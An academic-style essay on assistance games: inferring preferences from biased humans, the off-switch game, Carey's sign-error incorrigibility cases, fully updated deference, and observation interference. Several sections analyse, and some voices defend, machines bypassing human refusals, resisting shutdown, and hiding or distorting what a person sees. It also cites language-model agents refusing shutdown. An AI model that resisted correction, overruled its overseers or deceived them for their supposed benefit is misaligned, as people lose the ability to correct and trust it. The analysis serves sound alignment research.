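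These proofs describe what R could infer, which may be very different from what it is likely to infer. A prior that favoured modest rewards would rule out kitchen bonuses of 910. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their results, as long as the true one is still among them. H would also lose only 0.001 if R got the preference between tea and coffee backwards. Their distance doesn't reflect this because it depends on how policies rank, not on how much H stands to lose. They suggest that a less strict measure might allow weaker guarantees. But people can also choose almost at random when the stakes are high, for instance between two pension plans they don't understand. R would then see choices split as evenly as those between tea and coffee, but getting the preference backwards could be expensive.

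The results of 2022 and 2024 seem to conflict, since Hong and colleagues proved that the harm from a wrong discount factor has a limit. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that a single θ fits the data best, whereas Skalse and Abate point out that in most real cases many reward functions fit equally well. Hong and colleagues also measure the distance between parameters, but two sets of parameters can be very close and still rank policies in opposite orders. In the grid worlds and Lunar Lander, R only had to find the value of a goal or the position of a pad, so it could not infer spurious bonuses. R's sensitivity to a wrong human model therefore depends heavily on how much its designers already know about the form of H's reward function.

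### Biases that reveal what someone wants

A systematic bias can help R if R knows about it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with different biases, because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check R's answer. They started from the equation that defines optimal planning and changed one part at a time. Changing the discounting made the simulated people impatient, changing the probabilities made them optimistic or gave them an illusion of control, and changing the rewards made them more sensitive to losses than to gains. They generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, and R had to work out which of 64 reward functions a person had.

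When R knew the human's exact bias, nearly every kind of bias, at some strength, helped it learn more than perfect rationality did. The only exception was the bias that distorted gains and losses. After 30 steps, R learned most from a human with a certain degree of optimism.

Biased people can reveal more about what they want than rational people do, because their behaviour varies more with what they want. In a grid world, a large reward lay beyond a hole in the ice, and a smaller one was closer. A rational person always took the detour to the large reward, whether the small one was worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted person went for the small reward only if it was worth something, so their choice revealed whether it had any value.

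Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whichever reward function they had, so R still gave the right one about a 25 percent probability, as it had at the start. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, some overtook by leaving the road, and R became about as accurate as if it had narrowed the four possibilities to two.

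But when R assumed that biased people were Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. For example, if R saw the short-sighted person take the small reward, it would infer that the large one was hardly any better.

Often, though, R did much better when it knew the type of bias, even if it had its strength wrong. In the snack example, if R assumes that H multiplies the value of delayed things by 0.6, when she multiplies it by 0.5, it will infer that the snack is worth 7. That is much closer to 6 than the 11 it would infer if it assumed she was patient, and it puts the snack below the meal. But each simulated person had only one bias, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real people have a mixture, including some that nobody has discovered yet.

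### Playing the game with someone who errs

So far R has only watched H. In an assistance game, H also responds to what she expects R to do, so R has to predict her mistakes while planning its own actions. The 2016 method avoided this by treating the pair as one planner that chose an action for R and a complete rule for what H would do for each θ. This assumed that H would follow the rule, and it produced |Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ| combinations at each step. In a cooking game where each player has four possible actions and H may want any of four recipes, there are 1,024 combinations.

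Malik and colleagues solve the game with a generalised Bellman update, which modifies the standard step for computing the value of a plan.

1. R plans backwards from the end of the game. When it considers a given step, it already has a plan σ for how to respond to each of H's possible actions.
2. H knows θ. For each θ, R can therefore calculate Q(s, a, σ), the reward that H can expect from action a if R responds as planned. Here s includes both the state of the world and θ.
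3. R weights each action by π(a | Q), the probability that H would choose it given those values. The value of the plan is then V(s) = r(s) + γ · Σ π(a | Q) · Q(s, a, σ), where the sum runs over H's actions.

π puts all its weight on the best action if H is optimal, and spreads it over several if she errs. Either way, R only has to compare its own four actions, because it computes H's behaviour instead of searching through possible decision rules for her. In a game with two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory.

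R still has to know π, and π can depend only on the Q-values. This covers many kinds of random error but not the impatient H. If R itself barely discounts, the Q-values for a snack worth 6 and a meal worth 10 are almost the same whether or not the meal is delayed, but H's choice changes with the delay. R would have to include her impatience when calculating Q, so it would have to know about it beforehand. Another option is to learn π from recordings of people, as Laidlaw and colleagues did in Minecraft, but they knew what each player was trying to build.

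Malik and colleagues also tested what happens when R is wrong about H. Their simulated H either chose actions that would inform R or acted as if she were alone, with or without random errors. They trained a version of R to expect each of these four behaviours, then paired each version with all four. The table shows how often the pair made the right recipe.

| How H behaved | R expected teaching, no errors | R expected teaching with errors | R expected H to act alone, no errors | R expected H to act alone with errors |
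|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught, no errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Taught with errors | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Acted alone, no errors | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Acted alone with errors | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

In this game, H's behaviour mattered more than R's model of it. The right model helped most with the H who acted alone and made errors, but even then the pair failed more than half the time.

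Whether real people would teach is less clear. In a pilot study that Malik and colleagues call "very preliminary", 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, knowing which one was designed on the assumption that they would teach. That robot did clearly better when there were five possible recipes, but not when there were fewer, and ten of the 12 people preferred it. Many participants said they had behaved similarly with both robots, and one had always tried to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

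### The risk of expecting a teacher

An R that expects teaching can infer too much from what H does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac addressed this worry in 2026, and their building-block example shows how serious the problem can be. Suppose R starts with a 10 percent probability that H wants A, the shape for which only a side block is right. An R that expects her to act alone will always build B. An R that expects teaching will build A whenever she places a block at the side. But an H who acts alone and wants B places a block there half the time. The chances that she gets the shape she wants are as follows.

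| | R expects H to act alone | R expects H to teach |
|---|---|---|
| H acts alone | 90% | 55% |
| H teaches | 90% | 100% |

By expecting a teacher, R gains 10 percentage points if it is right and loses 35 if it is wrong. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that an R that expects a teacher responds more to what H does, and so gives her more control, however accurate its model is. An H who discovers what this R takes each block to mean can always get her shape. With an R that doesn't expect a teacher, an H who wants A will fail whatever she does. This is a good reason for R to expect teaching if H has time to learn how it interprets her choices, but it doesn't help an H who has only one chance.

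The solution also relies on H noticing very small differences. In the calculation, she reasons about a simpler robot that sometimes makes mistakes and expects her to act alone. Each correct block adds 1 point and each wrong one subtracts 1. If this simpler robot starts with a 1 percent probability on A and has a β of 1, an H who wants B gains only about 0.017 points by choosing the top over the side. H's own β would have to be around 270 for R to conclude from a side block that she probably wants A. R can assume such a β, but if real people are less precise, it will sometimes build A for someone who wanted B.

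### How much room for error there is

H loses a meal or a toy building because of these mistakes, but a much more capable R could do far more damage by making the same kind of error. Rohin Shah has suggested that assistance games may have narrow safety margins for this reason. A slightly wrong model of the human might give R a slightly wrong reward function, and if that function omitted something people care about, pursuing it could still be catastrophic.

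Shah doubts that it is easy to get the human model wrong in a way that makes R content to murder people, because there is so much evidence that people don't want to be murdered. They lock their doors, look before crossing the road and take medicine that tastes bad. A bias would have to distort all of this evidence in the same direction, and a bias like impatience, which might explain why someone skips her medicine, can't explain why she takes it.

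A reader of Shah's argument replied that the danger is greater if R learns only from what people do to achieve their goals. To compare possible futures for humanity, R would have to estimate how people's actions today make each one more or less likely. Boltzmann rationality is a poor model for this. Someone who wants a humane utopia is still very unlikely to write a short computer program today that would bring it about, even if such a program exists. If R expected her to take the best available action, it would treat her failure to write the program as evidence that she didn't want the utopia. The reader added that it isn't clear what R should do instead, since words are vague and people can compare two futures reliably only if they have accurate information about both.

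Shah agreed that Boltzmann rationality would work badly here, but he expected any realistic R to use other evidence too, including what people say. For example, people could tell R that a future of slavery would be terrible. R couldn't rely on every statement, but Shah thought it plausible that researchers could get acceptable results if they spent a long time on the human model.

Shah's point is strongest for wants that people show in many ways and that R could infer using any reasonable human model. Trade-offs between those wants are harder to infer. Almost everything people do suggests that they want to stay alive, but their behaviour is much weaker evidence of how much comfort they would give up now for better health at seventy. An R that mistook impatience for a considered preference would get this trade-off wrong, and observing more of the same choices would only make it more confident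 in the wrong answer.

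## Does the machine still defer to a person who errs?

If R is about to act on a wrongly inferred trade-off, H can limit the damage by switching R off, provided R lets her. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch even if it has no survival instinct, because, in Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) cites observations of language-model agents that refused to shut down so that they could finish a task, sometimes against explicit instructions. Those agents weren't playing an assistance game, so their behavior illustrates the problem but doesn't test Russell's solution.

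In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about what H wants would give R a reason to leave the switch alone. They modeled this as a small assistance game in which R moves first and has three options.

- R can act at once. The action is worth U to H, who knows U. R has only a probability distribution over it.
- R can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
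- R can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. H then either lets R go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

### Booking a hotel

In an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*, R is H's personal assistant and is deciding whether to book her into an expensive hotel. R thinks the booking's value to H, U, is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If R asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that H wants the hotel, in which case it is worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she says no and gets 0. Deferring is therefore worth more than booking, at 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

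Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a person who approves an action exactly when its utility to her is at least 0, because she then always gets the larger of that utility and 0. Deferring is strictly better than the alternatives if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her.

The result depends on H's answer carrying information about U. If a coin toss decided whether R could go ahead, asking would be worth only 5, half of the 10 R expects from booking, so R would do better to book without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about lightning, which might switch R off but would give R no information about the hotel.

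### Adding mistakes

Russell's figures assume that H never decides wrongly. The example is easy to extend to an H who gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the hotel is worth to her. She sometimes refuses a hotel she would have liked, and sometimes accepts one she will dislike, which costs her 20 on average. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 30 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 20 × ε = 18 − 26ε.

This is more than 10 only if ε is below 8/26, or about 31 percent. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) does a similar calculation for an R that is 90 percent sure H wants the hotel, and finds that this R defers only if H makes far fewer mistakes.

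| R's belief about U | Acting | Deferring | Highest ε at which R defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26ε | about 31% |
| Uniform from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41ε | about 1.2% |

The same calculation works for any belief. Let G be the probability that the action is good for H multiplied by its average value if it is, and let L be the probability that it is bad multiplied by the average harm if it is. Acting is worth G − L and deferring is worth G − ε(G + L), so R prefers deferring to acting when

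ε < L / (G + L).

In the first row of the table, G is 18 and L is 8. In the second, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5. R asks H only because she might prevent harm, so the less harm R expects, the lower her error rate must be for R to ask her.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow R any belief about the action's value and H any pattern of mistakes. They show that R's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and how likely H is to decide correctly in each case. Only H's wrongful refusals give R a reason to bypass her. If H approves every hotel, deferring to her is worth 10, the same as booking, so R loses nothing by asking. If she catches every bad hotel but refuses more than 44 percent of the good ones, R does better to book without her.

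Even a rational H can refuse wrongly. Agrawal and colleagues mention a version of the game by Garber and colleagues (2025) in which H and R each see only part of the situation. A perfectly rational H might turn down a good hotel because she didn't know that its price had fallen. If R knew this and had no way to tell her, her refusal would affect R's calculation just as a mistake would. H's private information, by contrast, gives R a reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even an R that knew exactly what H wanted could need an off switch, because H might know some fact that made R's plan disastrous.

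### When mistakes are rarer for big decisions

A constant error rate is crude, since people are more likely to get a decision wrong when little depends on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore suppose that H follows the Boltzmann rule, approving the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). They also suppose that R's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For this case Agrawal and colleagues found the exact point at which R stops deferring. R does best to defer if and only if

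|μ| ≤ βσ²/2.

(Here, as before, a higher β means a more reliable H, but both papers use β for the inverse quantity.) The proof for a positive μ takes four steps.

1. Deferring differs from acting only when H refuses, and she then forgoes U. The gain from deferring is therefore the average of −U multiplied by the probability that she refuses, which is 1/(1 + exp(βU)).
2. That probability can also be written as exp(−βU/2) divided by exp(βU/2) + exp(−βU/2).
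3. Multiplying a bell curve by exp(−βU/2) produces another bell curve of the same width, apart from a constant factor, with its centre moved down to μ − βσ²/2.
4. The remaining factor, −U/(exp(βU/2) + exp(−βU/2)), has opposite values at U and −U. Its average is therefore zero if the new curve is centred on zero, positive if the centre is lower and negative if it is higher.

If μ is negative, R compares deferring with switching itself off, and the same limit applies.

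Suppose R's belief has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 29, as in Russell's example. R will defer to anyone with a β of at least 0.024. A person at that minimum would refuse a hotel worth 30 to her a third of the time. If the mean is 40, the minimum β is four times as high, and a person at the new minimum would refuse the same hotel only 5 percent of the time.

If R has no uncertainty at all, it never gains by deferring, and it loses if there is any chance that H will decide wrongly. Sometimes we want a machine that doesn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has no uncertainty about its task, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

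A designer could make R defer more by making it less certain, but R would then be less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who programs R for a customer she hasn't met. R serves the customer best when it is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants. If it is less certain than that, it makes worse choices about what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

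R also needs to know how reliable H is. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model H's mistakes as noise in her estimate of each option's value, and assume that both players know how noisy that estimate is. If R overestimated the noise, it would bypass H when it should have deferred to her.

### Two machines that would each defer alone

Agrawal and colleagues also show that machines that would each defer when acting alone may not defer when acting together. In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and H, a marketing manager, can stop either one. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. H has a β of 1, so the limit for deferring is 0.5, and either agent would defer to her if the other campaign were cancelled. If both campaigns run, the firm splits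 its budget between them, and the combined value is 0.4 times that of the first campaign plus 0.6 times that of the second.

If the second agent launches without asking, the first agent's expected payoff is −0.10 if it launches too and −0.18 if it waits, because H might let only the other campaign run. The same is true with the agents reversed. If neither agent randomises, the only stable outcome is that both launch without asking.

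This can't happen if the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values. It also requires H to make mistakes. If she always picked the best available combination, waiting would be at least as good for both agents, whatever the campaigns were worth.

### Listening without obeying

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a result about free information, which I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose someone can find out which of several possibilities e is true before choosing an action f. On average she will do at least as well as if she had chosen straight away:

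Σ p(e) · max E[f | e] ≥ max E[f],

where each maximum is over the available actions. Neth objects that R may not value learning in this way. Good's proof requires R to maximise expected value and to be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes's rule. Designers might prefer an R that gives extra weight to the worst case, or one that works with ranges of probabilities when evidence is thin. Either kind of R may reasonably turn down free information in some situations. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, and an advanced R would realise that its own updating could go wrong.

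Neth's objection matters little in the original game. If H never errs and her answer takes effect automatically, she gets the larger of U and 0. Whatever U is, that is at least as good as either booking or doing nothing, so R can tell that deferring is best without weighing risks or updating its beliefs. The objection begins to matter when H's answer might be wrong, or when R has to interpret it and then decide for itself.

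Neth also objects that R may not expect to learn what H really wants. It might mishear her, or she might be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of a misleading answer in the case where R is 90 percent sure. Deferring is then worth 39.7, slightly less than the 40 that R expects from booking. If R asks and H refuses, R will still expect the hotel to be worth about 2.8 to her, because she would lose much more by mistakenly refusing a very good hotel than by staying in a slightly bad one. R will therefore book the hotel whatever she says, though it loses nothing by listening to her answer.

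A referee suggested to Neth that the machine is right to overrule a person who is probably mistaken. Neth accepts this when the machine's prior is reasonable. But designers made the machine uncertain about the reward function because they couldn't write down the correct one, and writing down the correct prior is presumably just as hard. Neth applies this to Russell's example of a machine with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine were confident enough that people wouldn't mind, it would go ahead without asking.

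The figure of 1.2 percent is less alarming than it looks because it comes from a case in which R thinks the worst hotel would do H only 10 worth of harm. Suppose R is 99 percent sure that its climate plan is worth 100, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it would do 5,000 worth of harm. G is then 99 and L is 50, so R would defer unless people were wrong more than about a third of the time. Even a very confident R can defer if it recognises how bad a mistake could be, so R is more dangerous when its beliefs leave out that harm.

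### A reward function with the wrong sign

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases of this kind. R can follow a safe plan worth 1, or a risky plan worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. H knows θ and tells R what to do, but R decides whether to comply.

In one case out of ten, the programmers have typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so R calculates that the risky plan is worth 54 when θ is 1. This faulty R is still uncertain about θ, but it expects at least 2 from the risky plan for either value, so nothing H tells it about θ can change its choice. H loses 50 when R is faulty and θ is 1, which happens 5 percent of the time and lowers her expected reward by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, so she would be better off without R.

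Carey then adds an off switch in several ways.

| Arrangement | What the faulty R does when it would cause harm | H's best expected result |
|---|---|---|
| R decides whether to obey the switch | ignores it | a loss |
| The switch overrides R | shuts down | a gain |
| The switch overrides R, but R can avoid the situation where it works | avoids it | a loss |
| R can avoid the switch, but gets a large reward for shutting down | shuts down, as does an R without the fault | nothing |
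| R gets as much for shutting down as for continuing, and avoiding the switch costs it a little | shuts down | a gain |
| R gets as much for shutting down as for continuing, and avoiding the switch earns it a little | avoids it | a loss |

The override works because it doesn't depend on what R believes. H orders the safe plan and, if R disobeys, shuts it down. She gets 1 when R works properly and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if R can avoid the switch, it needs a reason not to. Each of the rewards Carey tries either makes R shut down all the time or fails if circumstances change slightly.

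Carey reports that Milli and colleagues prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that R does H no harm on average by departing from her orders. These cases are consistent with that result because the theorem requires R's beliefs about θ to be correct given its evidence, while Carey's R has a faulty reward function that makes its beliefs incorrect. Disobedience helps H when R's beliefs are correct but can hurt her when they aren't, and she may not be able to tell which kind of R she has.

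Milli and colleagues also suggest that R check its own model by obeying H for a fixed number of steps and testing whether the model predicts her orders. If it doesn't, R keeps obeying her from then on. Carey describes an R that would pass this test and still do harm. H repeatedly picks a good action over a bad one, but R's model treats the two as the same action. R predicts her orders perfectly, and when it starts to act for itself, it always performs the bad one.

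Carey chose a sign error as his example because it is simple. Testing might catch that sort of bug, but he argues that a wrong prior or discount rate can have the same effect. To be sure of deferring, R would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to compute. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately, along with an R that has no reason to remove it. He thinks an assistance game could probably describe such a system, but he doesn't construct one.

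### When R has learned all it can

Even without a bug, R becomes more certain as it learns. In the formula for R's tolerance, L falls as R rules out the possibility of harm, and ε has to fall with it. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once R has learned all it can about what H wants, it has no reason to defer to her. If R can foresee this, it may already have a reason to resist her.

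In an example from Arbital's online reference article *Problem of fully updated deference*, R considers three reward functions equally likely. It starts to pursue one, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and concludes that the correct function must be one of the other two. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a concrete version, in which R has been making blue paperclips and now thinks that people want either red paperclips or yellow staples.

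Suppose the best R could do for people is worth 100. If it makes half of each, it gets 50. If it shuts down, the people will pursue what they really want, less efficiently than R could, and get perhaps 70. R therefore prefers shutting down to making half of each. But it could also get nearly 100 by preventing the shutdown, finding out which theory is true and then acting on it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this possibility as a limitation of their model. In the off-switch game, R can learn about U only by letting H use the switch. They write that if R had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide.

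If a designer made R believe that it can't learn any more by watching people, that belief would conflict with R's reason for shutting down in the example. R shuts down only because it believes that people will pursue the true objective, and if they do, their behaviour reveals that objective. If R did face uncertainty that no observation could resolve, it would average over the remaining possibilities and act as if it had a fixed reward function. Arbital's article concludes that an advanced R will resist shutdown just as much as a machine given its final reward function at the start.

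### The replies

Russell replied in Astral Codex Ten that "keep observing" is itself an action that R can propose. Unless R already knows what H will say, it does better to announce the action and let her switch it off. He says R will ask unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless, in which case he doesn't see a problem.

This reply assumes that H doesn't make mistakes. If R thinks that observing is almost harmless, L is close to zero. G may be very large, because what R learns could greatly improve everything it does afterwards. R's tolerance for error, L/(G + L), is then tiny, so R won't ask if there is even a small chance that H would wrongly say no. Yudkowsky's opposite claim, that letting people shut it down is never R's best option, is also too strong. R still does best to defer if it can't learn safely by other means and trusts H's judgement.

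The alignment researcher Ivan Vendrov replied that R resists only because it expects to do better for people than they would do without it, so what matters is whether it is right. If its prior includes people's true reward function and it reasons well, they would lose by shutting it down. Vendrov points out that the three reward functions R considers in Arbital's example don't include the true one. He therefore attributes the problem to a wrong prior, and to developers who may select machines for effective action more than for accurate beliefs. He adds that a bug could also make R wrong, but that bugs are a difficulty for almost any approach to alignment. Carey's examples suggest that some approaches cope with bugs better than others, since a switch that overrides R still works when R's reward function has the wrong sign.

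Rohin Shah doesn't think an assistant has to let people switch it off. Parents, for example, don't help an angry toddler by dying when he wishes they were dead. Shah also expects an assistant with a correct prior and human model to be very patient about learning. If it had a billion years to use the universe, it would be worth spending a thousand of them on a single question if the answer had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything that followed. But he acknowledges that nobody knows how to get the prior and human model exactly right, and agrees that an assistant that can't be switched off leaves less room for error.

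Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, restated the problem in a way that most of these people could accept. Uncertainty doesn't keep R correctable once it has all the evidence, so its learning method has to produce the right answer given unlimited data. Many researchers expect such a method to be very hard to design, and they want machines that accept correction so that they don't have to design one first. The problem of fully updated deference shows that they would still need one if they relied on uncertainty about rewards.

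### Two purposes for an off switch

Much of the apparent conflict arises because an off switch can serve two purposes. H can use it to tell R that a plan is bad for her, and the 2016 theorem shows why R would benefit from this information. She can also use it as insurance against the designers' mistakes. Carey is concerned with insurance, which has to work even when R's beliefs are wrong, so it can't depend on those beliefs. The theorem and the examples in which R refuses to defer are both correct.

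Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about how far from the truth R's learning will end up. Russell says that if R settled on a reward function that was off by 0.1 percent, so that people still got 99.9 percent of the value, they would be much better off than without it. Yudkowsky expects any learning rule people can currently state to settle so far from human values that acting on the result would destroy everything people care about. Neither proves his claim. Russell stipulates that people lose very little value from the error, which a small error in the parameters doesn't guarantee. Yudkowsky generalises from proposals he thinks have failed. Christiano, for much the same reason as Shah, considers it very unlikely that realistic uncertainty about what people want would lead R to kill everyone.

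Christiano also reports a more modest hope from a conversation with Russell. Learning people's values may be hard in the limit, but cognitive science could keep pace with AI, so that R's best guess would always be good enough to act on. Christiano finds this mostly plausible as a brief stopgap, or if AI systems automate much of the cognitive science.

He also thinks R might learn that people want to be able to correct it. H would then value being asked, apart from what her answer achieved. If being asked were worth 5 to her in the hotel example, the R that was 90 percent sure would still defer to her if she erred up to about 13 percent of the time, instead of 1.2 percent. It would also have a reason to ask even when it knew what she would say. But R would have to learn this value like everything else about H, and a bug like Carey's could reverse its sign too.

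## What must the person and the machine already know about the game?

When H refuses a hotel, R can tell what she wants only if it knows what she thought the hotel was like. Assistance games avoid this complication by assuming that H and R have the same knowledge of the states, the available actions and their effects, the prior, and each other's moves, and differ only in what they know about θ.

The optimal joint policy also requires each player to know that the other knows these things, to know that the other knows this, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common knowledge.

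In the building-block example, a side block suits both shapes, a top block suits only B, and R starts out thinking that B is much more likely. R can infer from a side block that H wants A only if an H who wants B would avoid placing one. She will avoid it only if she knows that R would take it to mean A. If she thinks R will build B whatever she does, she may as well put her block at the side. So R must know how to interpret her choice, she must know how R will interpret it, and R must know that she knows this.

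The shared prior matters for a similar reason. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that it lets either player work out what R believes after each move. If R expects H to act as if alone, a side block leads R to build A only when R's prior probability for A was above one third, so an H who doesn't know R's prior can't tell whether her block will be enough.

### Finding out what she likes

H may not know θ herself. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* models a person who has fixed tastes but must discover them. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player has several arms to choose from and learns how well each one pays by pulling it. Each round has three steps.

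1. H asks for one of the options, based on what she has had so far and how much she liked it.
2. R sees the request and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. H receives R's choice and finds out how much she likes it. R doesn't find out.

If H already knew her tastes and only occasionally asked for the wrong drink, R could bring whatever she asked for most often. If she is still learning her tastes, this rule can fail forever. Suppose H knows that she enjoys tea half the time. She would enjoy coffee four times in five, but she dislikes her first cup. If she always asks for the drink with the best record so far, she will never ask for coffee again, and R will keep bringing tea.

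An R designed to account for H's learning can occasionally bring her coffee when she hasn't asked for it, and do so less often over time. She learns more about coffee from each cup, so eventually she asks for it, and R then follows her requests. The paper proves that some R can get the pair to settle on the best option whenever H asks most often for the option with the best average so far.

R can also help someone who learns badly, if her requests are informative. For example, H might ask for the same drink again after a good cup and switch after a bad one. On her own, she would never settle on one drink and would keep drinking tea about 29 percent of the time. But R can tell from each request whether she liked her last drink, so it can choose as well as if it had tasted the drinks itself.

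In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this H and her assistant lost 3.5 points compared with always choosing the best option, while the best unaided learner lost 3.2. The table shows how much R's help changed the reward of five kinds of learner.

| How H chooses what to ask for | R knows how she learns | R thinks she already knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with occasional random requests | +2.13 | −3.95 |
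| Repeats after a reward, switches otherwise | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal planning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

R could have avoided the loss in the last row by granting every request, so the loss comes from an imperfect training method. R still helped the next three learners when it wrongly assumed they followed the learning rule in the first row, though less than it could have. A rough model of how people learn may therefore be enough in some cases, but the simulations included no real people. The model also leaves out decisions like choosing a career, where R can't have H try each option a dozen times.

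In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) made the rewards observable and H risk-averse. In a brief evaluation, robots that knew about the risk aversion corrected for it and increased the team's utility. The correction helps H only if her caution is a mistake and not something she would stand by.

### Being wrong about the world

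H may know exactly what she wants and still choose badly because she misunderstands how the world works. People who crashed in the video game Lunar Lander tended to misjudge gravity, so their crashes don't show that they wanted to crash.

The same confusion is harder to spot when R doesn't know the goal. Suppose H takes a medicine whose side effects are worth −3 to her. Relief from her symptoms is worth 5, and she believes the medicine works 90 percent of the time, so she expects relief worth 4.5, which outweighs the side effects. In fact it works 10 percent of the time. An R that assumes she knows this will infer that relief is worth more than 30 to her, because otherwise a 10 percent chance of it wouldn't justify the side effects. R might then choose a treatment that always works but has side effects worth −20 to her, which would leave her 15 worse off than if R had done nothing.

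Watching H take the medicine again won't help R, because she would make the same choice whether she strongly expects it to work or badly needs relief. But R can tell her the real odds, and if she then stops taking it, R can infer that relief is worth less than 30 to her. This is one advantage of playing a game with H over only observing her, though it works only if she believes R.

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) identify conditions sufficient for H to avoid false beliefs. If she knows the rules of the game and R's policy, she can form calibrated beliefs about the world, meaning that what she considers 70 percent likely happens 70 percent of the time. If R changes its policy from one game to the next, she also needs to know how. If she is unsure of the policy, calibrated beliefs about it are enough. These conditions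 are demanding, since the H who takes the medicine doesn't know the rules of her game, and few people could describe the policy of any software they use.

### What H doesn't see

Emmons and colleagues, who include Russell, let each player see only part of the world's state. R's actions can then affect what H sees as well as what happens. By their definition, R interferes with H's observations if it takes an action that leaves her with less information about the world when another action would have had the same effects and immediate reward. They asked whether an R that shares H's goals perfectly would ever do this.

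In their main example, H wants to install CUDA, which lets programs run on Nvidia graphics cards, and asks her computer, R, to list the available versions. Of the ten versions, only some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. R can see which ones work, but H can't. R can hide any of the versions before she sees the list, which gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions. Only one of these hides nothing. H then installs a version from the list, and both players receive 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't.

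Suppose six versions are available and two work. If R hides nothing, H has to guess, and she succeeds a third of the time. If R hides the four that don't work, she succeeds whichever version she picks, and she can take the list at face value without decoding it.

Whether R has kept information from H depends on what she knows about R. If she knows that it hides exactly the versions that don't work, she can work out from the short list which ones do, which she couldn't have done from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that every such game has an optimal pair of policies in which R doesn't interfere in this broader sense, which assumes that H takes R's whole policy into account. If she doesn't know the policy, she will wrongly believe that four of the versions are unavailable. That does no harm here, but if R were mistaken about which versions work, she would never see the one she needed.

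R hides versions only because it has no other way to share what it knows. If R could message H, it could show her the full list and tell her which versions work. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

R also has no need to interfere if it sees nothing that H doesn't. For example, R installs CUDA on a remote machine, and the installation succeeds half the time. H can then run an experiment worth 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. With error logging off, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so H won't run it. With logging on, she runs it only after a success, and the pair earns 0.5 on average. The best R therefore switches logging on and lets her see its failures. By contrast, earlier research that Emmons and colleagues cite found that training on human feedback can reward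 a system for hiding error messages.

These reassuring results assume that H plays her part in an optimal pair. If she doesn't, R can have other reasons to interfere. Suppose H has to choose between two computers. She cares a lot whether a computer is designed for graphics processors or for ordinary ones, and a little about the brand. R will later have to choose between the two types for her. If both computers on offer are of the ordinary type, her choice reveals only which brand she likes. If R makes one of them look like the graphics type, her choice will reveal which type she prefers. Most people would call this deception, even though R does it for her benefit. R doesn't need to do this if H can tell it what she prefers, but Emmons and colleagues point out that asking her before every decision would be a burden.

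H's mistakes can give R a reason to interfere even when neither player has private information. In another example, H has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. R can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. Suppose H follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. With the summary, she knows that the better setting is worth 4 on average, so she picks it 98 percent of the time and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, she picks it 99.9 percent of the time if it is worth 7 but only 73 percent if it is worth 1, and earns 3.86 on average.

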